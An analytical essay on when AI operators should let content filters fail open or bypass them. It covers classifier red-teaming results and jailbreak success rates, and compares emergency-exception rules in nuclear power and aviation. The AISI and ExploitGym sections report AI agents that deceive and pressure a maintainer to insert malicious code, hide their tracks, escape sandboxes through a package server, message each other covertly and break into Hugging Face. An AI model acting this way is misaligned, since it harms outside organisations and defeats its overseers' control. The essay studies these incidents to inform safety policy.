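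Failing closed didn't keep these sites protected, because their owners needed to be online and improvised bypasses that were broader and probably lasted longer than planned ones would have. The Exchange administrators did something similar, and users of an AI service could too. When hosted models refused Hugging Face's requests, its staff moved to a model that ran outside any provider's filter. A service that plans to fail closed should give its users a safer alternative, such as a less capable model, because some of them will otherwise find their own.

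Cloudflare said it would review how its modules behave when they hit errors and add more global "kill switches" for individual features. Such switches would let staff turn off a broken bot detector while leaving the firewall on.

### Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic stopped a service because it couldn't carry out a check, though the check was required by a legal order and no filter had broken. On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to restrict access for foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

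The problem resembled a filter failure. Anthropic had to separate permitted users from forbidden ones but had no working test, so it could either let everyone in or let nobody in. Letting everyone in would have violated the order. An operator with a broken filter usually has more freedom, because it can compare the harm of passing all requests with the harm of stopping them.

The suspension shows that a service can stay closed for weeks when the missing check is hard to build. The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June, two weeks after the order. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after 19 days, and only because the government had lifted the controls the day before. Anthropic doesn't report having found a way to check nationality in the meantime.

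Stopping also had a downside for safety, because the partners who used Mythos 5 for cyber defence had to work without it for those two weeks. But the order named only Anthropic's two newest models, so customers could presumably still use its older ones.

### Choosing by type of harm

To choose a default, the operator can compare the harm of an hour without the service with the harm of an hour without the filter. Let *b* be the number of harmless requests in an hour and *c* the average harm from refusing one of them. Let *h* be the number of harmful requests that the filter would have stopped in that hour, and *d* the average harm from letting one through. Failing open does less harm when

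*h* × *d* < *b* × *c*

The invented service from earlier receives about 41,700 harmless requests an hour, and at its stricter setting the filter catches about 4.1 harmful ones in that time. Letting all requests pass while the filter is down is therefore better only if the average harmful request does less damage than refusing about 10,200 harmless ones.

That condition is easy to meet for crude language, since few people would shut down a service for 10,200 users to prevent one insult, but it is very hard to meet for instructions that could help someone build a biological weapon.

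The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If attackers notice the failure and send ten times as many harmful requests, the break-even point falls from about 10,200 harmless requests to about 1,020. It falls by the same amount if the service can send everyone to a safe but less capable model and users lose a tenth as much as they would from a refusal.

The averages also hide whether anyone can undo the harm. Someone whose request fails can often try again an hour later, just as Exchange could deliver its queued mail. A working exploit stays in circulation after the filter returns. When the harm from stopping is temporary and the harm from passing is permanent, the operator should lean towards stopping even if the two sides look roughly equal. Applied to some common types of harm, this reasoning suggests defaults along these lines:

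| What the filter guards against | An hour without service | An hour unchecked | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude language in an office writing tool | Work waits | Offensive text that people can delete | Pass, with a label saying that the text is unchecked |
| Leaks of personal data | Work waits | Nobody can take the data back | Stop |
| Encouragement of self-harm | A person in crisis gets no reply | A person in crisis may get dangerous advice | Show a fixed message with a crisis line |
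| Help with cyberattacks | Programmers and defenders lose the model | Exploits that stay in circulation | Use a less capable model |
| Help with biological weapons | Research waits | A small chance of mass deaths | Stop |

In the self-harm row, passing the request and stopping it could both hurt the same person. A prewritten message avoids the worst harms of both, so "pass or stop" can be too narrow a choice.

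Using different defaults for different harms is difficult in practice because the filter itself sorts requests into categories. When it breaks, the operator can't tell which requests are about biology and which merely contain swear words. Separate classifiers for separate harms solve part of the problem, because the operator then knows which check is missing. The product also limits which harms are likely, since a weak model inside a spelling tool can't give much help with a weapon. But if a capable general chatbot relies on one classifier for everything, its default has to suit the worst harm that classifier covers.

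## What can go wrong while a filter is off?

The harm from turning off a filter depends on how much protection it added to the model's own refusals, and on how much someone can do before it is turned back on. Anthropic has published the most evidence on both points, nearly all of it about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For cyberattacks, the best evidence comes from two sets of tests in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents ran with filters off and took action against real organisations.

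### What classifiers add to trained refusals

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early large test of Anthropic's approach. The researchers put input and output classifiers around Claude 3.5 Sonnet and invited 405 red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to get answers to ten questions about weapons. About 183 took an active part, for prizes of up to $15,000.

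Anthropic was mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on nearly every question in a field, because someone building a weapon would need many answers. The red-teamers spent roughly 4,700 hours looking for one, and no method they submitted got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict to sell.

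The researchers tested a sample of the red-teamers' prompts with different protections in place to separate the effect of the classifiers from that of the model's training.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Trained refusals | About 14% |
| Trained refusals and an input classifier | 2% |
| Trained refusals and both classifiers | 0.5% |

In this sample, attacks were 28 times as likely to succeed with both classifiers off (second row) as with both on (bottom row). Even the unprotected model gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time, probably because the red-teamers had changed the meaning of many questions to get them past the filter.

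In a second test, the researchers used known and new tricks to build jailbreaks aimed at chemical weapons. The jailbreaks worked in 86% of attempts without classifiers and in fewer than 5% with them. This version of the filter caused very few additional refusals of ordinary traffic. Both comparisons used a model from 2024, and newer models may refuse more reliably on their own.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives the results of a later public challenge. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first of eight chemical weapons questions, only four answered all eight. Those four took an average of 50 hours, and each needed at least 33. After answering seven questions, they needed at least three more hours to answer the eighth.

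An automated grader told the participants how they were doing, which is help a real attacker would lack. But Anthropic warned that the classifiers it actually deployed were smaller and tuned for fewer false positives, so they might be easier to beat.

The newest published results are better still, though they rest on very few successful attacks. Red-teamers working for Cunningham and colleagues spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found no universal jailbreak and one "high-risk vulnerability", an attack that gets at least six of eight answers in reasonable detail. An older design had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four, so the new system is probably stronger, but the difference between one and four isn't conclusive.

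Expert attackers outside the prize programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. So universal jailbreaks may exist even if no one in a prize programme finds any.

### Why an open gap is worse than a jailbreak

An attacker who gets past the filter usually gets worse answers, because the disguises that fool a classifier also interfere with the model's response. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 using difficult science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. With the classifiers off, an attacker still has to get around the model's trained refusals, but no longer has to disguise the conversation to fool a classifier. In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that effective methods for getting around trained refusals were public and easy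 to find for most models.

A filter that misses some harmful requests can still be very useful against a project that takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues sketched a model in which building a weapon takes many steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each one. If there are ten steps, the chance of getting detailed answers for all of them is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Suppose that switching the filter off raises the chance for each step to 95%. The chance of getting all ten is then about 60%, roughly a hundred times higher. This exaggerates the difference, since a real attacker can retry failed questions and partial answers also help, but it shows how a moderate change in the chance of getting each answer can greatly change the chance of getting them all.

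Even a very small gap in filtering can matter. During the 2025 test, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic found that the classifier had worked, but a software error let up to 128 tokens of text, roughly a hundred words, reach the user after the classifier had flagged the answer.

Anthropic's safety argument allows for some periods of weak protection. Anthropic judged its protection sufficient even though it expected good, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on up to one day in every five to ten, or 36 to 73 days a year. In a footnote, it described any period when the output classifiers are down and the model answers harmful queries as "somewhat akin to (although worse than)" a period when universal jailbreaks are available.

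A two-hour bypass may matter even though Anthropic already tolerated whole days of weakness to jailbreaks. Anthropic counted on those jailbreaks to degrade the model's answers, which turning off a filter does not do, and the hours of bypass add to the exposure from existing jailbreaks. Anthropic's argument also dates from May 2025. Anthropic has since released models that it considers much more capable in biology, and an amount of exposure that was tolerable for Claude Opus 4 may be too much for Fable 5.

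### Does weapons misuse take weeks?

The best argument that a short gap in filtering is safe comes from Anthropic's threat model, which describes who might misuse its AI and how. Anthropic assumes that a non-expert trying to make a weapon would need "substantial and persistent guidance", meaning dozens of queries over weeks or months, because the work takes that long.

Suppose an attacker working on a 60-day project asks one question a day, as problems come up. A four-hour bypass at a random time during the project will cover one-sixth of a question on average, so the filter will still check nearly all the questions.

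The result is very different if the attacker can prepare, because someone with 60 questions ready could ask them all within an hour and save the answers. Anthropic concedes that a non-expert might get a useful plan in a short time and then carry it out without AI. It was not confident about how likely this was and provisionally left such threats out of its main analysis, although it believes the classifiers reduce them too.

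How much an attacker gains while a filter is briefly off depends largely on whether they can know their questions in advance. If an experiment fails in the fifth week, the attacker needs to ask about that particular failure, and by then the filter is back on. Anthropic thinks that anyone with months to spend would benefit far more from continuing advice than from one short session. That seems plausible, but a capable model could also list the most common failures and their remedies in that one session, reducing the need for later questions.

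An experiment in the appendix of Anthropic's report gives some evidence on the other side. Anthropic asked 24 people with science or engineering backgrounds but no biology experience to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. They could spend up to 16 hours over two or three days. One group had only internet search, another also had a model without safeguards, and the third had a safeguarded model and a tool that applied a known jailbreak.

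Experts graded the plans. The jailbreak group did about as well as the group with only internet search, while the group with the unsafeguarded model did significantly better than either. Anthropic ran the trial to find out how much the jailbreak degraded the model, but the trial also showed that two days with an unsafeguarded model were enough to improve a novice's plan.

Each group had only eight people, and writing a good plan is much easier than producing a virus. The unsafeguarded model also lacked trained refusals, so it was more permissive than a model with only its filter switched off. Nobody had just an hour of access, so the trial doesn't show whether a very short bypass is dangerous. It does make a weekend-long bypass look risky, and short ones can add up to a similar exposure. Ten two-hour bypasses would give a patient attacker 20 hours, more than the participants had.

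### Harm from a single answer

Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little guidance. The assumption about weeks of questions offers no reassurance about these threats.

Someone writing a scam message or looking for code that exploits a known flaw may need only one useful answer, and a single reply can harm a person in crisis. In such cases, the damage starts with the first harmful request after the filter is turned off and grows roughly in proportion to how long it stays off. The stricter filter in the hypothetical service described earlier catches about 4.1 harmful requests an hour, so turning it off for ten minutes lets through about 0.7 on average, and turning it off for a full day lets through about 98.

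Cutting a bypass from two hours to one therefore halves this kind of harm. The benefit is harder to predict for a weapons project, because an hour might be useless to someone who needs months of advice but enough for a well-prepared attacker. The weapons case still deserves more weight in many decisions, since a very small chance of mass deaths can outweigh a large number of scam messages.

AI agents don't fit either pattern well. A user makes one request, but the agent may then take hundreds of actions over several days without asking for anything else.

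### AISI's cyber tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced models can do, including whether they could carry out cyberattacks. It ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models in an evaluation that it halted on 28 July 2026. Each agent had to break into a simulated network and find a protected piece of data, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full abilities, and had given the agents live internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

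| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 took such actions in about a fifth of its runs, although most of the 17 came from one agent's long effort to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent invented several people to press a maintainer into approving the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only the alertness of the people involved had prevented it.

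Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going outside the permitted scope. But similar behaviour occurred in runs where the agent had everything it needed. OpenAI points out that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet. AISI can't yet say how far the agents believed the people they were contacting were real.

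The behaviour began on 25 July, but the first alert came on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. AISI stopped every run within about an hour of that alert. An operator who plans to end a bypass as soon as something goes wrong could also act late, because they won't know to end it until monitoring detects the problem.

AISI then studied the behaviour in simulations, where it could not harm outsiders. On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

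A bypass that an operator has used safely with one model may be more dangerous with the next. AISI says it was too slow to reconsider internet access, which it had judged an acceptable risk for earlier models.

### The evaluation behind the attack on Hugging Face

Two weeks before the incident at AISI, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hosted models then refused to help Hugging Face's responders. The agents were taking part in ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol.

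The models ran without three safeguards that protect OpenAI's public products, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. They lacked the cyber classifiers, which were off, the production system prompt, and "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they run. The production system prompt is the set of standing instructions that tell a deployed model, among other things, to stay within bounds. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*, its first public account, describes the models as having "reduced cyber refusals", which may refer to the missing classifiers or to a change in the models themselves.

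OpenAI relied on isolation instead. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that was supposed to have no open route to the internet. Agents could get software packages only through an internal server. They found weaknesses in that server and used it to leave messages for one another. There had been several warnings by the time they got out through it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
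|---|---|
| By 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package server, and an internal team notices some of the activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads to the evaluation, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders discover that agents have taken administrator control of the server, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cyber evaluations after blocking the weaknesses it knows about |
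| 8 July | Agents begin reaching the internet through a different weakness |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 19 July | Another alert leads to a wider investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and starts to contain them |

Running without classifiers was reasonable only as long as the isolation held. The isolation had failed by late May and failed again in June, yet OpenAI kept running the evaluation after the June alert and restarted it two days after finding the compromised server. OpenAI now says that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know at the time how significant the agents' messages were.

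Credentials that an agent steals and accounts that it creates during a bypass may still work after the filter is restored. Ending the evaluation on 13 July would not have undone all of its effects. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model found security keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the server. On a smaller scale, AISI saw agents reuse accounts that another agent had created.

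The account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, so they didn't review the May and June failures or the response that began on 19 July.

### Would the filters have stopped the agents?

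Neither case directly shows what effect turning the filters off had. To measure that, AISI or OpenAI would have needed to run the same models on the same tasks with the filters on. AISI's 122 runs compared models and test networks, all with the classifiers off.

OpenAI tested its safeguards after the attack. It reports that its classifiers would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe, and that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. The model's tendency to attack systems outside the test fell to less than 1% of its earlier level when it ran with the production system prompt and the software that surrounds it in OpenAI's coding product. OpenAI calls the auto-review and system-prompt results preliminary, and it has an interest in showing that its public products are safer than its laboratory.

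The classifier result is limited evidence because ExploitGym asks models to write exploits. A classifier that flags exploits would have interrupted the evaluation even if every agent had behaved as intended. OpenAI hasn't shown that the classifier could distinguish an agent attacking its assigned target from one attacking Hugging Face.

The large fall in attacks came from the system prompt and the surrounding software, which are not filters. An operator who switches off only a classifier during an emergency would normally leave both in place, along with auto-review. In that respect, an ordinary bypass is probably less dangerous than the Hugging Face attack suggests.

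Both cases may understate the risk in another respect, because they were planned tests and nobody was trying to use the agents to hurt Hugging Face or the open-source project. A public service always has some malicious users, who could direct an unfiltered agent at a target they choose.

The tasks were also unusually hard. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages to one another. OpenAI let some agents work for much longer than its public products allow, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join in. Most everyday requests are nothing like this, but a request made in an emergency could be. A responder might give an agent access to the live network and ask it to get a locked system running again by morning, without realising that there is no permitted way to do so.

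## When is switching a filter off justified?

US law lets some people break safety rules in an emergency. The exceptions for nuclear plants and aircraft have conditions that also make sense for AI filters.

### Emergency rules in nuclear power and aviation

A US nuclear plant's licence includes technical specifications, which set operating limits and the steps to take when equipment fails. In an emergency, 10 CFR 50.54(x) lets the licence holder depart from them if the action is "immediately needed to protect the public health and safety" and there is no obvious permitted action that would protect the public adequately. Under 50.54(y), a licensed senior operator must approve the departure first, according to the US government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR).

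The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, proposed this rule in 1982. Until then, its regulations had allowed no departures. NRC (1982) gave an example from the accident at Three Mile Island, a plant in Pennsylvania. Staff needed to close off certain tanks to keep nitrogen out of the reactor core, but the technical specifications prohibited this because nobody had foreseen the situation. The agency concluded that absolute compliance could prevent a company from protecting people. It did not intend the rule for cases where there was time to amend the licence.

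Pilots have a shorter rule, 14 CFR 91.3(b). In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot in command may deviate from the general flight rules "to the extent required to meet that emergency", according to the eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*. A pilot whose cabin is filling with smoke may leave the assigned altitude without permission, but may not ignore rules unrelated to getting the aircraft down. The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *Emergency Procedures* (2015), adds that a pilot who departs from an air traffic control clearance must notify controllers as soon as possible and get an amended one.

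Both rules exist to keep people safe, apply only when someone has to act immediately, and limit how far that person may go. The aviation rule states that limit explicitly, while the nuclear rule allows only "reasonable action" and only when no adequate permitted action is apparent.

Neither rule mentions lost revenue. The NRC handles needless shutdowns separately, according to its *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants*. If following the licence would force a plant to shut down or reduce power with no safety benefit, the agency may decide not to enforce the requirement. Unlike in an emergency, the company can't make that decision itself. An AI company that is losing customers because its filter is too strict can also respond in the ordinary way, by changing its policy or building a better classifier.

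An AI filter guards against people, who may take advantage when it is off, so the security rules for nuclear plants are a closer parallel than technical specifications, which mostly guard against accidents. Under 10 CFR 73.55(p), a plant may suspend security measures in an emergency if it meets the same test as in 50.54(x), and it must reinstate them "as soon as conditions permit", according to the eCFR. So the NRC accepts that plants must sometimes suspend even their protection against deliberate attackers. Part 53, a newer set of reactor rules that includes the eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, uses almost the same test.

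The case for an exception is weaker for AI in one respect. A pilot can't stop in mid-air, and a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so doing nothing can be deadly. An AI company can usually close its service, which ends the risk of misuse through it. Closing may still hurt people who depend on the service, but to justify switching the filter off, the company has to show that closing would be worse than running without it.

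### A test for AI filters

Adapted to AI, the two rules suggest that an operator may switch off a filter only if all of these are true:

1. Serious harm is happening now.
2. The filter is causing the harm or blocking its remedy.
3. No narrower measure would work in time.
4. The added risk is smaller than the harm, and the operator can contain it.
5. The operator can restore the filter at once.

The test uses "serious harm" because "public health and safety" would exclude most cyberattacks. The attacker at Hugging Face, for example, had stolen credentials, which can do a lot of damage without injuring anyone. But the harm counts only if it falls on users or outsiders. If operators could count their own lost sales, they would switch filters off too often, because they would keep the revenue while other people bore most of the harm from misuse.

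Frustration doesn't count as serious harm either. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* describes complaints from people who use AI coding tools to reverse-engineer devices such as smart TVs. One user claimed OpenAI had banned their account for examining Samsung televisions. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, called the blocks largely accidental and said the company was fixing the problem. The complaints may be fair, but someone who wants fewer adverts on a television can wait for the fix.

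The operator should also check whether the filter is causing the harm. During an outage, someone may suggest switching off the classifiers to free computing capacity. If the filter didn't cause the shortage, the operator can usually turn away some requests instead, as OpenAI did in February 2026.

A mistake that affects one user rarely requires changing a filter for everyone. On 17 October 2026, during a day of nationwide demonstrations, Meta's automated security system suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings Coalition, a group opposed to President Trump. The system had mistaken activity by a Claude AI tool for bot traffic, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension*. The timing made the error damaging because the group was using the account to get people to vote early. Meta restored the account after about 90 minutes, apparently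 without turning off bot detection for anyone else, though organisers remained locked out for longer.

A narrower measure is useful only if it is available in time. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a developer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to look for security problems in their own product. It found one that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. The developer complains that an exemption takes several business days, requires an identity document and may not be granted. No attack was under way, so this case fails the test for switching a filter off anyway. During an attack, an exemption that takes days to get would be an alternative only if the developer had obtained it beforehand.

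The operator needs some way to notice misuse while the filter is off. Anthropic has a system that asks Claude to assess each conversation for harm immediately after it responds, but the system doesn't block anything. On Fable 5, it flags 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. Those figures measure agreement with another classifier, so the system may catch a smaller share of all harmful conversations. Anthropic also says the system may miss people who deliberately try to get around the safeguards.

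An operator could use this kind of monitoring to detect rising misuse and identify the accounts responsible. That helps against a scammer who needs the model for every new message, but not against someone who wanted one working exploit and already has it.

The operator also has to be able to act on what the monitoring finds. If restoring the filter takes 40 minutes, an attacker who appears just after the switch-off has at least that long to act. Staff should therefore test the restoration process before they switch the filter off.

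Hugging Face's lockout meets the first condition, and it may meet the second, depending on whether a separate filter or the model itself refused the requests. It fails the third because the responders had another model they could run themselves, and a provider that wanted to help could have exempted one company instead of removing the filter for everyone. The rerouting of GPT-5.3-Codex users affected more people but fails the first condition, because most of them got slower and weaker answers rather than suffering serious harm.

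### Comparing the harms

An earlier section compared passing requests with stopping them during one hour with a broken filter. An operator deciding whether to bypass a filter also has to consider how long it will stay off, irreversible harm, and other ways of dealing with the incident.

Let *m* be the expected additional harm from ordinary misuse in each hour without the filter, and *t* the number of hours. Let *p* be the expected permanent harm that doesn't grow steadily with time, such as the harm from an attacker who saves up questions and asks them all as soon as the filter goes off. Finally, let *a* be the harm that the operator avoids by switching off the filter instead of taking the best alternative. Switching off does less harm when

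*m* × *t* + *p* < *a*

The last term is easy to get wrong. If a faulty filter is blocking 50,000 people an hour but a fallback model could serve most of them nearly as well, switching the filter off helps those people only a little, so counting all 50,000 as helped would overstate the benefit. The alternatives also include closing the service and leaving the faulty filter on until someone repairs it.

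Suppose a service, much busier than the one in earlier sections, receives 1,000,000 requests an hour, of which 10 are harmful. Its filter stops 95% of the harmful requests, and the model would answer all 10 if the filter were off. Switching the filter off therefore raises the average number of harmful answers from 0.5 an hour to 10, an increase of 9.5.

A bad update now makes the filter also block 50,000 harmless requests an hour, and the repair will take two hours. Switching the filter off for those two hours lets through 100,000 more harmless requests and 19 more harmful answers, or about one harmful answer for every 5,300 harmless requests. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the service does.

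Suppose that a shopper loses 5 cents' worth of time whenever a shopping assistant's filter wrongly blocks a request, and that a harmful answer, such as text for a scam, does $50 of damage on average. If shoppers have no alternative to the assistant, switching the filter off avoids $5,000 of harm and adds $950. If they can use the shop's ordinary search page instead, and lose only 1 cent's worth of time each, switching the filter off avoids just $1,000. The net benefit is then only $50, so a small error in any estimate could reverse the result.

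Even if switching the filter off would clearly do more good than harm, the shop would fail the test because nobody is suffering serious harm. The test can be this strict because the shop can make the change through its normal procedures, and shoppers lose very little by waiting. If the filter really isn't worth having, the shop should remove it permanently or design it to fail open.

Now suppose the service gives first-aid advice after an earthquake, and the filter has started treating descriptions of injuries as violent content. If one in 10,000 blocked requests leads to a death that an answer would have prevented, the fault will cause 10 deaths in two hours. If human call-takers could prevent eight of them, switching off the filter would prevent two more deaths than relying on the call-takers. If one in 100 harmful answers causes a death, the 19 additional harmful answers would cause 0.19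 deaths on average, so switching off the filter is clearly better.

Closing the line would be far worse than leaving the faulty filter on, because nobody would get an answer. Switching the filter off would still be justified if attackers noticed and sent ten times as many harmful requests, because the expected deaths from misuse would rise to 1.9, slightly below the two that switching off would avoid. But if the call-takers could prevent 99% of the deaths, switching off would avoid only 0.1, and the operator should leave the filter on.

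For a **model able to help with weapons**, permanent harm matters most. Suppose a prepared group could use the two hours to get help with an attack that would kill 100,000 people. The operator could instead close the model and send everyone to a weaker one, which would cause 0.01 expected deaths because there is a small chance that someone urgently needs the stronger model. Switching off the filter is better only if the chance of enabling the attack is below 1 in 10 million.

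Nobody can estimate such a small probability with any confidence. An operator who thinks it is 1 in 100 million could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, which would make the decision badly wrong.

| Service | Expected harm added in two hours | Harm avoided, and the alternative | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping assistant | $950 | $1,000, compared with ordinary search | Leave the filter on |
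| Emergency line | 0.19 deaths | 2 deaths, compared with human call-takers | Switch it off if no narrower measure works |
| Model able to help with weapons | Unknown, possibly many deaths | 0.01 deaths, compared with a weaker model | Close the model and use the weaker one |

The request counts are the same in all three rows, so an operator can't set one acceptable number of harmful answers for every service. The operator has to estimate what harm the answers could do and what users would lose. Those estimates will often be poor, especially during an incident, but writing them down shows which one the decision depends on. For the emergency line, the decision depends on how many people the call-takers can help, which the operator could find out by phoning them.

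### Should some filters always stay on?

The weapons example might suggest a simpler rule, that nobody may ever switch off certain filters, most obviously those for child sexual abuse material and mass-casualty weapons.

The argument for an absolute rule against switching off the filter is very strong for child sexual abuse material. It is hard to imagine an emergency in which generating such material would help anyone. An image based on a real child can harm that child for as long as copies exist. Making or possessing the material is also a crime in most countries, even if a company's emergency procedure allows it.

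A faulty filter may block help that people need. A child might describe abuse and ask for help, or a parent might ask a doctor's chatbot about a rash. If the filter mistakes these messages for sexual content, leaving it on could keep a child in danger. An absolute rule against switching off any classifier related to such content would require leaving the filter on even then.

The operator can avoid most of this problem by basing the rule on the type of material. The check on generated images and on sexual text about children always stays on. If that check breaks, the operator stops image generation, which nobody needs urgently. A separate filter that flags mentions of abuse in users' messages could still have an emergency setting that connects the child with a trained person.

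Mass-casualty weapons are a harder case because an emergency could require the same knowledge that the filter restricts. After a chemical attack, doctors might need to know how the substance behaves and how to treat exposure. During an outbreak, scientists might ask about changes that make a virus spread more easily, and Fable 5's filter still reroutes virology questions. If the stronger model could save thousands of lives, the possible harm from keeping the filter on would no longer be tiny compared with that from switching it off.

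The history of the nuclear rule supports this objection. The NRC once allowed no departures, and Three Mile Island showed that the people who write rules can't foresee every accident. A company that never allows a filter to be switched off similarly assumes that no unforeseen emergency will require it.

Doctors and scientists responding to an outbreak don't need the public's filter turned off, because the operator can give them an exemption. A rule that the public's filter is never turned off also gives attackers one less reason to fake an emergency, though they might still fake one to get an exemption.

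Thousands of clinics could still need answers at once when the exemption system has failed. The operator would then have to decide whether the emergency was genuine and whether the stronger model was necessary. Suppose that, of 20 incidents that seem to meet those conditions, only one does. An operator who switches the filter off each time takes the risk 20 times to get the benefit once. The exception is worth having only if that one benefit exceeds the combined risk of all 20.

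Switching off a filter against mass-casualty weapons seems unlikely to be justified. A more sensible policy would be to never switch it off for the public, prepare exemptions for hospitals and public health agencies, and take the model offline if the filter fails. This policy could be wrong in some extraordinary emergency, but it is probably still better than relying on a tired incident commander to recognise that emergency correctly.

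The same reasoning doesn't apply to every serious category. Filters for violence and self-harm cover subjects that come up constantly in emergencies, and one wrong answer, though it may be fatal, usually harms only a few people. If operators could never switch off any of these filters, the earthquake line would have to keep refusing people who described their injuries.

### Will people stretch the exception?

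Any exception that depends on words like "serious" and "immediately" is open to abuse. A manager under pressure might describe a wave of complaints as serious harm, or claim there is no time for a narrower measure that is merely inconvenient. If the first bypass causes no visible damage, the next may seem easier to justify, even if the first was only lucky.

The NRC faced a similar problem with its 1982 proposal. It acknowledged that the rule gave companies little guidance on which situations qualified, and it asked for comments. The current 50.54(x) still doesn't define an emergency. The NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* proposed further guidance in 2008, which suggests that the wording alone hadn't settled every question.

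A complete ban also has problems. Some people obey it when they shouldn't. The NRC wrote in 1982 that companies were "understandably reluctant" to act against their licences, even to deal with an emergency. Others ignore the ban and improvise, as some of Cloudflare's customers did when they routed their visitors around its protection. Without an approved procedure, an operator under enough pressure may still switch off a filter, but with no agreed limits and perhaps no record.

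Writing separate rules for separate reasons can keep an exception from growing. US nuclear law covers national security emergencies in a different paragraph, 50.54(dd), which requires a law passed by Congress or an order from the president. A plant manager therefore can't treat national security as a kind of public safety and rely on 50.54(x). The security rules added severe weather as another ground, to protect the guards. This was done through a published rule, not by someone reinterpreting the old one during a storm. An AI company could likewise list the harms that justify switching off a filter and change the list only through its normal policy process.

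The company can also require a wide margin, such as an expected benefit at least ten times the expected harm. The shopping assistant falls far short of that, while the emergency line, with two deaths avoided against 0.19 added, barely meets it. The factor of ten is arbitrary, but it makes an optimistic guess about misuse less likely to determine the decision. How well any of these limits work will also depend on who can authorise a bypass and how often they overuse that authority.

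An operator can meet the condition about narrower measures by being unprepared. If it never sets up exemptions, separate filters or a fallback model, it will never have a narrower measure available in time. That might excuse its first bypass, since the people in danger aren't to blame for the lack of preparation. But the operator should then have to build the missing measure, and if it hasn't done so by the next similar incident, the lack of an alternative is no longer a good excuse.

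## Who should be able to authorise it?

During an incident, the people who can switch off a filter fastest often shouldn't make that decision alone. The engineers on call have the access and know what has broken, but they are under pressure to restore service. They see the benefit of switching off the filter within minutes and may never hear about the harm. The team that owns the filter knows what it protects against, but its members may be asleep when the incident happens.

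In June 2026, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's on-call staff faced a similar decision and advised that the ExploitGym evaluation did not need to stop.

### Incident command and emergency changes

Many software companies handle serious incidents with a version of the incident command system, which fire services in California developed in the 1970s. The incident commander decides what to do next and assigns the work, but usually doesn't change the systems directly. An operations lead makes the changes or directs the engineers who do, and a communications lead keeps customers and managers informed. Having one commander prevents conflicting changes and makes clear who can approve a risky step.

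Letting the incident commander decide works well for most outages because the commander and the users both want the service back. A filter also protects people who may never have used the service, such as the owners of a network that someone wants to attack. Nobody on the incident call is responsible for representing their interests.

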